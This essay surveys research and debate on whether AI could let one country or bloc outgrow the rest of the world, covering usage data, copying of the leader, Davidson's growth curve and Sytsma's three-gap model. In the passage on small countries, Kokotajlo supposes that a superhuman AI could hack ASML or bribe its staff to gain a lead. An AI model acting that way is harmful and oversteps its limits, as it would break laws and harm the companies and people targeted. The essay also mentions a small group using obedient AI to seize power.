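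People also use AI differently from country to country. Programming accounted for more than half of all use in India, against about a third worldwide, which is consistent with India having a large software industry and little AI use outside it. In high-use countries, people also used Claude for education, science and business. People in low-use countries were more likely to hand Claude a complete task, while those in high-use countries tended to work through it with the model. This difference remained after Appel and colleagues adjusted for each country's mix of tasks. They suspect that early adopters everywhere may prefer to delegate, so the difference isn't good evidence that Nigeria is automating faster than Singapore.

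The index may leave out the use that matters most for the deployment date. Businesses often connect their own software directly to Claude instead of typing into the website, and 77% of that business use handed tasks over to the model, compared with about half on the website. Appel and colleagues had no breakdown of this use by country, so a factory or an insurer that ran almost entirely on Claude through such a connection would not affect its country's score.

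Murugan and colleagues ask how much of a country's work AI could affect, whether or not anyone there uses it yet. They start from scores that the International Labour Organization (ILO) gave to occupations. For those scores, 1,640 workers judged how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, experts reviewed the judgements, and a model trained on the results rated nearly 30,000 tasks. Murugan and colleagues then average the scores over each country's workforce:

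nᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼeⱼ / Σⱼ cᵢⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is the number of people in country i who work in occupation j, and eⱼ is that occupation's score. If clerks scored 0.5 and farmers 0.1, a country with equal numbers of each would score 0.3.

Among 141 countries, Luxembourg had the highest AI exposure score, 0.37, because of its large financial sector. Burundi had the lowest, 0.14, so Luxembourg is about 2.6 times as exposed. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of jobs in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers are in farming. The share of these white-collar jobs alone explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries.

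The 2.6-fold gap in exposure is much smaller than the gaps in use, but countries with higher exposure do use AI more. In the fitted relationship, a rise of 0.10 in exposure goes with 12 times as much Claude use per person and, in Microsoft's data, with roughly 20 percentage points more of the working-age population using AI. Across the full range from Burundi to Luxembourg, that relationship implies a gap in Claude use of well over two hundredfold. Rich countries have more office jobs, and people with office jobs use more AI. Exposure does not appear to be an independent cause of the gap, since it adds almost nothing to the prediction once Murugan and colleagues include national income and the share of white-collar jobs.

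Murugan and colleagues also assume that an occupation involves the same work everywhere, so a software engineer in New Delhi gets the same exposure score as one in San Francisco. They had no suitable job data for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia, so the ranking leaves these countries out, even though China is one of the two countries that build AI near the frontier.

None of these studies shows a country past the threshold. The usage figures count conversations or people, which is a poor measure of how much of an economy runs on AI. The exposure scores estimate what AI could do, and even Luxembourg's is far below 1, the score at which AI could do everything a country's workers do. The ILO published the underlying scores in 2025, so they miss what newer models can do. An update would probably raise every country's score, but it still would not measure how much work AI had actually taken over.

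AI can also affect a country through another country's economy. Tajikistan received money from workers abroad equal to 47.9% of its GDP in 2024, most of it from Russia. Its exposure to AI at home is low, at 0.222, because relatively few Tajiks there do work that AI could take over. When Murugan and colleagues include the exposure of the economies that pay the migrants, the figure rises to 0.300, about the same as Russia's. If AI cut wages or jobs for migrants in Moscow, families in Tajikistan could lose much of their income before AI changed work at home.

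## Could other countries catch up by copying the leader?

A country that trails in AI can read the leader's papers, hire its researchers, buy its products or steal its files instead of inventing everything again. Chinese developers are only months behind the best American ones today, and copying is probably part of the reason. In a long series of blog posts in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether copying would still work once progress became much faster.

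### The debate of 2008

The posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps every improvement to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success.

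The closest real case Hanson knew of was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later the team had lost most of its funding, and it never overtook its rivals. Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like that, a project that shuts itself off will run short of ideas even if it starts well.

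Yudkowsky thought AI would differ from Engelbart's tools because a smarter AI is better at making a still smarter one. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%. Those estimates don't apply directly to current AI, because developers now train it on data instead of writing its knowledge by hand.

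Hanson listed factors that affect how far a winner finishes ahead of its competitors. Leaks, shared standards and needing one another's inputs keep competitors close, while legal barriers to sharing and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the gaps between them. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, but the two disagreed about how strong each factor would be once AI began to improve itself.

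In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the leading country is not already far ahead of the runner-up because knowledge crosses borders. This answers an apparent objection to his own view, that if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the country that knows the most should pull further ahead every year. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. He contrasts this with early humans and chimpanzees. Genetic improvements in human ancestors could not enter the chimpanzee gene pool, so the chimpanzees fell further behind.

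An AI leader's discoveries might spread to rivals, as industrial know-how does, or stay with the leader, as genes stay within a species. Yudkowsky described both extremes. In the local one, the few leading projects publish little, and their AIs differ so much that one project cannot use another's improvements. A seven-day lead could then become enormous. In the global one, many projects have similar AIs, and whoever finds an improvement earns more by selling it widely than by keeping it. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected very large returns from AI that improves AI. But chess programs had progressed faster after developers began sharing their code, which helped persuade him that the global extreme was "not completely unthinkable".

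As of 2026, few companies are at the frontier, and Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they rarely share data on their training. Yet their models are alike enough to compare on one scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a curve showing how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied with Anthropic's curve for the same measure. If two developers' systems are that similar, an improvement that works for one has a fair chance of working for the other.

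### Six ways for knowledge to get out

The simplest way to copy a leader is to learn from what it publishes, and a small hint can be enough. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph showing how its scores rose as it used more computing power on each answer. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. A leader can stop publishing, but it will struggle to sell a product without showing what the product does. Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to agree on safety. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that a curve OpenAI published "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki published it anyway because he thought common safety measures were more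 urgent.

A country can learn more by hiring the leader's researchers than by reading their papers, because researchers also remember which experiments failed. The leader's government could forbid researchers to work for foreign rivals, or keep foreigners out of its laboratories. Either rule would keep away some of the people the leader wants, since few scientists would happily join a laboratory they could never leave. Neither rule would affect researchers who had already left.

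Some developers release open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can then download and run. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A leading company can easily keep its own weights private, but it can't recall any it has released or stop others from releasing theirs, and Chinese developers release many. If the American government banned open weights at home, foreign customers who wanted them would probably use Chinese ones. A downloaded model leaves out much of the knowledge needed to build it, so a country can run and adapt it without learning how to train the next one.

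Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anyone who rents the leader's AI over the internet can save its answers and train a different model on them. Yudkowsky's local scenario assumes that rival AIs would be too unlike each other to trade what they had learned, but distillation works between very different models because the answers are ordinary text. To hinder it, a developer can hide the model's reasoning, limit how many questions a customer may ask and close suspicious accounts. These measures also annoy honest customers, and the only complete block is to stop selling access. Delaying the release does less harm to the developer's business. Imitators can't distil a model through a public service until it goes on sale, so if the developer first uses its best model privately for three months, they have to start three months later.

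Davidson considers both spies and hackers hard to stop. A leader could vet its staff, disconnect its computers from the internet and let fewer people see each part of the work, but researchers who can't see their colleagues' results will repeat some of their mistakes. A thief may gain a lot, since stolen weights provide a finished model at once, and stolen code and notes may show how to build another.

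Physical goods are harder still to keep from a rival. Davidson finds it unrealistic to prevent another country from getting any copies of a new chip, phone or robot to take apart. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally through Malaysia despite existing controls. But a smuggled chip is useful to its new owner mostly for computing. Taking it apart reveals more about its design than about the manufacturing process, which may be harder to copy. To keep such goods from rivals, a leader has to give up exports and stop its allies from passing the goods on.

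Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default, because blocking it means stopping sales that firms want to make. AI that does mental work is most valuable when combined with factories, machines and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. In Davidson's example, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots then build more robots in Germany, and after that the technology is very hard to keep from the Germans. The US government could forbid the sales, but the companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese competitors.

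Davidson leaves two objections to the argument unanswered. American companies might buy up the foreign factories, and they might instruct their AIs not to help anyone copy the products. Either would make Germans less likely to learn how to make a product from its being made in Germany.

### When no human holds the secrets

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed with Davidson in a written exchange in 2025. His first objection was that people leak, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If a leader's AIs make progress 100 times as fast as people do now, a foreign engineer who needs a year to understand a new product will finish long after it is obsolete.

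Kokotajlo also expects leaks to become rarer. Today many people at AI companies know things that rivals want to learn. Once AIs do the research, there could be no humans who know the important secrets, and rivals couldn't place human spies among the researchers. Kokotajlo thinks it would be much easier to stop all those AIs from leaking than to stop an industry full of people. A country with better AI would also be harder to hack.

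Davidson accepted that spying and hacking would decline, but doubted they account for much of the spread of technology. Selling o1 and publishing about it probably mattered more, and a company with no human researchers would still want to sell. Davidson also asked why copying should stay slow. If AI can design a product from scratch 100 times as fast as people can, it should be able to copy one at least that fast, because the existing product offers clues.

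Kokotajlo, it turned out, had assumed that only the leader had superhuman AI, while Davidson had assumed that the followers had good AI too. A calculation with invented speeds shows how much this difference matters. Suppose that copying a new robot takes a year of work at today's human pace, while the leader advances at 100 times today's pace.

| Who copies the robot | Speed (people today = 1) | Time needed | Leader's progress in that time, in years at today's pace |
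|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 1 | 1 year | 100 |
| An older AI | 20 | 18 days | 5 |
| The leader's own AI, rented | 100 | 4 days | 1 |

Only the ratio of the two speeds matters. In the last row, the follower loses no more ground than it would today, even though everything happens 100 times as fast. In the first row, copying the leader is almost no use.

Kokotajlo replied that a follower would usually be near the top of the table. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's software research runs at 100 times human speed, a project six months behind still has AI worse than the best human researchers. Davidson largely conceded this case. He estimated that a six-month lead in such an explosion might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that Germans using Chinese AI could plausibly be too slow to catch up.

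Davidson gave two reasons why followers might still catch up. First, if several American companies have equally good AI, one of them will probably sell Germany a version that can copy American products, whereas a single company with both the AI and the products would have good reason to refuse. Second, the software explosion may stall while the world still needs years to build robots and factories, which would give followers time to get AI nearly as good as the leader's and use it. Kokotajlo agreed that followers might almost catch up in the second case, but he expects factories to multiply so quickly that a six-month lead would already have been decisive.

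Neither Kokotajlo nor Davidson had measurements to settle the question. Kokotajlo called the industrial part of *AI 2027* an extremely unconfident guess, and Davidson describes his essay as speculative. Kokotajlo's case is stronger for building AI, because a developer can hide its code. Davidson's is stronger for using AI and for making the products it designs, because a company can't earn money abroad from either without giving foreigners some access.

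Work inside AI companies is moving towards Kokotajlo's picture but still far from it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* confirms that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next ones. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, although some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A doubling is far short of a factor of 100, and rivals can rent many of the same agents. The researchers also still know what they are working on, so they can publish it, sell it or take it to another employer.

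### DeepSeek-R1

Davidson and others cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as the example of fast copying. OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025. According to Forethought, DeepSeek copied and improved on training techniques that American companies had developed. It then released the weights, so anyone could build on the model.

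R1 shows that a rival can follow quickly after a public hint, even without the full method. It shows less about a leader that tries to hide its progress, since OpenAI had announced o1 and put it on sale. DeepSeek also had skilled researchers and a large stock of chips, which most countries lack. OpenAI also kept advancing, and released the next model in its reasoning series on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out.

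### The falling cost of a given score

Falling costs seem to help countries that copy the leader. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a score first becomes possible, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition brings the price down.

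The lower price helps a country that wants to use AI, but o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna are both OpenAI models, so the company that first reached the score also made it cheap, with no foreign imitator involved. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at every level of ability. A follower that gains from lower prices may just be renting more AI from the leader.

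How far prices fell also depends on what one counts. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that the price of a given quality roughly halved each year, a much slower decline than 13-fold. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use so much more text to reach an answer. A firm in Lagos that pays for finished work may therefore have seen no fall in price.

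These are all costs of running AI. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is more useful evidence about building it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall in this requirement at several-fold a year, but the estimates behind that figure range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Kaplan, writing from inside Anthropic, attributes most recent gains in ability to better algorithms. He writes that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had typically guessed.

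If ideas matter more than outsiders thought and chips matter less, then blocking chip exports holds followers back less, and one leaked idea helps them more. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) calls the figure really bad news for treaties that would slow the spread of AI by monitoring large groups of chips, because smaller, unmonitored groups might be enough. One reply pointed out that the figure covers "most" models, so the strongest may have needed more.

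Part of Kaplan's account also favours the leader, because he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so a country with few chips may have enough for the final training run but not for the hundreds of trials that showed what to train. It would then depend on leaked ideas, and Kokotajlo expects the leaks to stop.

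A copied idea may also be less useful to a country with fewer chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as the training run gets larger. In an example with made-up numbers, the same technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. China, which is short of chips, could therefore gain less from copying. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, though this compares two sites rather than two countries.

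### Last year's level and this year's gap

A follower can reach every level the leader has reached, at a fraction of the original cost, without narrowing the gap. Suppose the leader reaches level 1 in 2030, level 2 in 2031 and level 3 in 2032, and the follower reaches each a year later for a thirteenth of the price. The follower's progress looks impressive on any one test, but it remains a year behind. To narrow the gap, it has to move through the levels faster than the leader. Lower costs don't ensure that, because the leader can usually use the same savings to go further.

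The commenter who told backslashN that the strongest models may have needed more also made some guesses that illustrate how this could work in training. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival that knew those methods could match it with 10²⁶. But Anthropic could use the same methods on its next model, which the commenter guesses will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, fifteen times what the rival would need to match Fable 5.

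For many purposes, older AI is good enough. A hospital that needs reliable translation gains little from a model that can also design chips. A country passes the threshold when its AI can do nearly all human work, even if another country's AI is better. If costs keep falling, copying could bring many countries to that point within a year or two of the leader, provided they have the chips and electricity to run the AI. How much this delay hurts them depends on how fast the leader grows in the meantime.

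## Could the first country pull away for good?

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, a follower that is one year behind stays poorer by the same proportion. The leader pulls away only if being ahead also makes it grow faster. Davidson argues in Forethought's essay that this could happen after AGI because size alone might make an economy grow faster. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, relies on a different mechanism, in which better AI, wider use of it and more hardware each help to produce the others, so the size of the leading country hardly matters.

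### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

Today a country can spend extra output on machines, but it can't quickly turn output into workers. AGI and robots would remove that limit, because a country could buy chips and robots that do people's work. This new labour would produce more output, which would buy still more labour. Davidson expects this loop to make growth superexponential, for example along the curve Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where an economy's growth rate is k times its size.

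Suppose two countries neither trade nor copy each other. One starts at size 2, the other at size 1, and k is 0.01.

| Year | Leader's size and growth rate | Follower's size and growth rate | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2% | 1, 1% | 2 | 67% |
| 40 | 10, 10% | 1.7, 1.7% | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100, 100% | 2.0, 2.0% | 51 | 98% |

In year 50 the formula gives the leader infinite output, while the follower has just reached the size at which the leader started. The follower is on the same path, always 50 years behind, but the gap in output widens as growth speeds up.

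A lag can leave a country far behind even if growth never approaches infinity. In a footnote, Forethought considers a leader that starts 50% larger than the follower, which at today's 3% growth puts it about 14 years ahead. If growth eventually settles at one doubling every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader ends up 128 times as large.

The curve also implies a simple rule for how much growth the argument needs:

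R − 1 = (R₀ − 1) × G,

where R₀ is the ratio between the two economies at the start, R is the ratio now, and G is the number of times the leader has multiplied its own size. By year 40 the leader in the table has grown fivefold, so R is 1 + 1 × 5 = 6. A leader that starts with two thirds of the total has to grow 98-fold to reach 99%. One that starts with 51% has to grow about 2,400-fold, and its growth has to keep accelerating all the way. If both countries ran into physical limits and settled at a common growth rate once the leader had grown a hundredfold, the 51% country would hold about 84%. That is a large lead, but the other country would still matter.

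### The 50% condition

Forethought treats countries that trade extensively as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the rest of the world would start out three times its size and would outgrow it. A country or bloc can therefore outgrow the others only if it has more than half of world output when trade between them stops.

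Davidson doubts that the United States could reach a majority by trading with other countries one at a time on favourable terms. A country that would shrink into insignificance without a deal has little bargaining power, and the United States has not passed 50% through trade in the past hundred years.

A bloc could pull away more easily than a single country. According to Davidson, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. The United States might also pass half on its own if AI raised its share enough. Davidson uses Britain's eightfold rise as a guide, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70% of world output.

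The footnotes in Forethought's essay show that Davidson multiplied the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight. That takes it from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 73% of the total. For China, the ratio goes from 1:4 to 8:4, or two thirds of the total. Using the ratio is reasonable, because multiplying a 25% share by eight would give an impossible 200%. Britain was so small in 1500 that multiplying its share or its ratio gives nearly the same answer.

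The dates are a bigger problem, because Davidson's eightfold rise runs from 1500 to 1900 and much of it came before the industrial revolution. Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* allows the same calculation from later starting dates. It gives Britain 9.1% of world output in 1870, its highest share at any date in the table.

| Starting date | Britain's share then | Growth in Britain's ratio to the rest by 1870 | American share after the same growth |
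|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 8.7-fold | 74% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.4-fold | 53% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8-fold | 38% |

If Britain's growth is counted from 1700, the United States barely passes half of world output, and if it is counted from 1820, the United States falls well short. To get a comfortable majority, you have to include two centuries of growth that had nothing to do with steam engines, or assume that AI will benefit its leader more than steam benefited Britain. That assumption may be right, but the British figure doesn't support it. No country has more than a third of world output at any of the eleven dates in Maddison's table, and Britain's share had fallen to 3.3% by 1998.

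Total output is also a crude measure of a country's capacity to grow, because it includes haircuts, rents and lawsuits, which do little to help build robots. In the comments under the essay, Davidson and Kokotajlo settled on a better measure: the country's share of the world's machines and factories, weighted by how useful they are for further growth. The line between winning and losing could therefore be quite different from 50% of GDP.

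### What it costs to leave

A country that stops trading loses whatever it used to import. Forethought's main example is chips, which no country can make alone. The United States would have to work out for itself what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print the finest circuits. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If the American economy produced more than half of the world's output before the break, it would still do so afterward and could then outgrow the others. The United States might only have to threaten to stop trading, since other countries might accept terms of trade that preserve its lead. It could also withdraw gradually, so that its output grows more slowly for a while but never falls.

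Davidson suggests that cutting off trade might slow the leader's growth for only a few weeks. On his curve, that holds only if the leader does it late. In the example above, a leader of size 10 grows at 10% a year. If it loses two thirds of its output, its growth rate also falls by two thirds, and it needs 20 years to get back to size 10. At size 100, recovering from the same proportional loss takes two years, and at size 1,000 about ten weeks. A leader therefore has good reason to keep trading until its growth is very fast, but that gives its rivals more time to learn from what it sells.

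The equal loss is also a convenient assumption. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and its output falls by two thirds, while the output of the other countries, which keep ASML and the Taiwanese chip factories, falls by only one third. The leader then has about 43% of the total, and by Davidson's argument, the others would now outgrow it.

The last condition is that the leader stops its technology from spreading. Davidson thinks this would take a very large effort, and it is the point he is least sure about. Each sale abroad teaches the foreign country something about how to make the product. The seller doesn't bear the resulting loss to the leading country, so the government would have to ban the sale or make the buyer pay extra for what it learns.

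Few governments would want to shut out every other country. A democratic American government would have to exclude other democracies and make its own citizens poorer in the short run. Davidson finds two cases more likely. In the first, the United States and its allies could extend today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. In the second, a small group could seize power in the United States, use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, and block any trade that threatened its lead.

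### Would the winners split again?

A bloc that has outgrown everyone else could itself split, with some members leaving the others behind. Forethought gives the example of a hundred people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who see this coming might refuse to join the first bloc, because they can't be sure of a place in the next one.

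Davidson doesn't think the objection is fatal. People join coups even though they might be ousted in the next one. Members of a bloc might use AI to make binding promises to each other, or share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group among them could claim for itself. And if the winner is a single country, its government can prevent part of the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the last two answers the most convincing. One reader wondered where the government would get that power if AI had made a few people enormously richer than everyone else.

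The rule for the ratio weakens both the objection and Davidson's argument. If 51 people outgrow 49, they need to grow about 2,400-fold to reach 99% of the total. If 26 of them then outgrow the other 25, they need to grow roughly another 2,400-fold. Acceleration may well stop before the second split is complete, so the 25 have less reason to fear being left behind. For the same reason, a bloc that starts with a bare majority may never get far enough ahead to make the rest of the world irrelevant.

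### Could a small country do it?

The 50% condition comes from a simplified case in which every country gets the technology at the same time. Kokotajlo thinks that a head start could make up for small size. In a comment on Forethought's essay, he argued that even Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027* and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Partway through the example, he noticed that it failed if the United States had over ten times as much computing power, because the Americans would soon catch up, so he stipulated that they would need six more months. Israel would meanwhile sell software, drugs, films and advice to the world, spend the proceeds on minerals and equipment, and build robots that build more factories.

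Davidson replied that the leader would need other people's machines and knowledge, and that the owners could charge for them. ASML, for instance, could turn down a poor offer, wait six months and deal with whoever came second. Foreign governments could also tax any production on their soil. Kokotajlo thought that a superhuman AI could hack ASML, bribe its staff or buy directly from its suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work against a company that keeps its secrets offline and in its employees' heads, and expected that buying from the suppliers would delay the leader by many months.

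How fast factories can multiply matters even more. Davidson did the arithmetic for the extreme case of one AI company outgrowing the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of buildings, machines and other physical capital. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of that capital and has nine months before anyone else matches its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world.

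When he published the essay, Davidson thought this unlikely, because he expected capital to double only about once a year just after AGI. After a reader questioned that starting point, he agreed that the growth should be counted from later, after the software explosion, when the company's AI is much better. This made the scenario more plausible to him. But he also came to think a lead of about six months and a starting stock of about $250 billion more realistic. At one doubling a month, $250 billion would grow in six months to only $16 trillion, or 4% of what everyone else has. To catch up in that time, the company's capital would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson still thinks the company would probably fail. Much the same calculation applies to a small country, except that it would start with its existing roads, power stations and factories.

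### Space

Even a country with 90% of world output might not keep that share. Its growth would stop once it reached the limits of technology, and other countries could then gradually catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the leader took 90% of the solar system's energy, the other countries would have only 10% even after they mastered all the same technology.

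This would lock in a lead but not necessarily create one. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of space, particularly if others saw what was at stake and hurried to claim the rest. Its share could reach 99% only if the race for space favoured whoever starts first, and Davidson left open whether it does. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* likewise asked whether settling the solar system adds any advantage beyond that of fast growth on Earth.

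In a podcast of November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed several possible advantages. The episode notes in Forethought's *ForeWord* mention scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs through trial and error, and building with material already in space. According to the notes, SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States could then combine a quarter of world output with nearly all of the means of reaching space. But rivals could build rockets too, so for this lead to matter, it would have to last until somebody can put large-scale industry in orbit. Davidson and Parrack also discussed a question separate from growth, whether the United States would shut rivals out by force.

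### Three gaps that feed each other

Davidson's curve has one variable, the size of the economy. Sytsma's model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap x measures how much better the leader's technology is, the deployment gap z how much more it uses AI, and the hardware gap h how much more computing capacity it has. Each is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. These are the yearly changes:

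dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start. They widen the gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade, after which the other terms determine the outcome.

Each λ measures how a gap affects its own growth. If λ₁ is negative, the technology gap tends to close because the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, the gap halves every five years if nothing else affects it. Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion as a positive λ₁, where better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, so the gap widens by itself.

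The remaining terms connect the gaps. Using AI on a large scale produces experience and data that improve it (β), and better AI spreads to more uses (ρ). A country can't run more AI than its chips and power stations allow, so when z is larger than h, τ pulls deployment back down, and the leader learns only from the AI it can run. A richer country can also afford more hardware, so the income gap y increases the hardware gap at the rate μ.

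If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, y equals x + z. In a slower version of the model, the leader's stock of buildings and machines takes years to catch up with its income, which delays the divergence but can't prevent it.

A lead can reinforce itself even if technology leaks to the follower, in a loop Sytsma calls a development flywheel. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20% a year if left alone, so λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2. With plentiful hardware, the gaps grow if β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂, which is 0.04. The lead therefore fades if β and ρ are both 0.1 (a product of 0.01) and grows if both are 0.3 (a product of 0.09).

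When hardware is scarce, money can have the same effect. The leader earns more, buys more chips, runs more AI and learns more from it. The lead then grows if βμ is greater than λ₁(λ₃ + μ). With λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, this requires a β above 0.6. If the leader doubles its reinvestment, so that μ is 0.1, a β of just over 0.2 is enough. The shortage of chips helps the leader here, because the follower can't afford to expand as quickly.

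### Four archetypes

Sytsma first worked through four illustrative cases, or archetypes, each with the same six-month head start.

| Archetype | Technology gap by itself | Learning (β) and uptake (ρ) | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | closes fast (λ₁ = −0.25) | 0.05 and 0.1 | back near equality |
| Intelligence explosion | widens (λ₁ = 0.1) | 0.1 and 0.1 | enormous gap |
| Development flywheel | closes fast (λ₁ = −0.2) | 0.9 and 0.9 | comparable income gap |
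| Stable gap | closes at medium speed (λ₁ = −0.15) | 0.2 and 0.4 | lasting but limited gap |

In the flywheel archetype, the leader pulls away because using AI improves the AI so much. This happens even though there is no intelligence explosion, the AI is no more productive than a person, and the leader's technology leaks to the follower faster than in the stable gap archetype.

In the stable gap, the archetype closest to the present, one country stays ahead for decades, with neither catch-up nor runaway growth. This depends on scarce hardware. In this archetype β × ρ is 0.08 and λ₁ × λ₂ is 0.0225, so with unlimited chips the lead would grow. With limited chips, the gap closes in the equations, but its half-life is around 32 years, so it looks constant over a 20-year run. A large fall in the cost of chips and power could therefore turn a stable gap into a widening one, even though cheaper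 chips might seem to help the follower.

### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from wide ranges. He counted how often the leader's income per head was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. A gap that large means the leader's growth rate was about 26 percentage points higher on average.

| Head start | Gap closes (fast / slow investment) | 100-fold gap by year 20 (fast / slow investment) |
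|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gap is growing but hasn't reached 100-fold. In most of these it is still small, and on average the leader is only about 30% richer after 20 years. Someone living through such a run would probably not notice that it was a diverging one.

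A longer head start raises the share of runs in which the gap reaches 100-fold but hardly affects how often the gap closes. The equations more or less guarantee this because they are linear apart from the hardware ceiling, and in a linear system the size of a gap doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks. So we can't use the model to find out whether a two-year lead would be decisive where a three-month lead would not, since both leads move in the same direction by assumption.

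Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. The leader's reinvestment in hardware drove the gap in 80 others, and the flywheel did so in only two, since a leader that expands its use of AI that fast soon runs short of chips. The 96% somewhat overstates the role of explosions, because Sytsma put every run with a positive λ₁ in that group, even if the other loops caused much of the gap. With an explosion, the gap typically took about ten years to reach 100-fold. Without one, it took about 14.5 years, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's shorter article of the same name.

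### If the follower acts late

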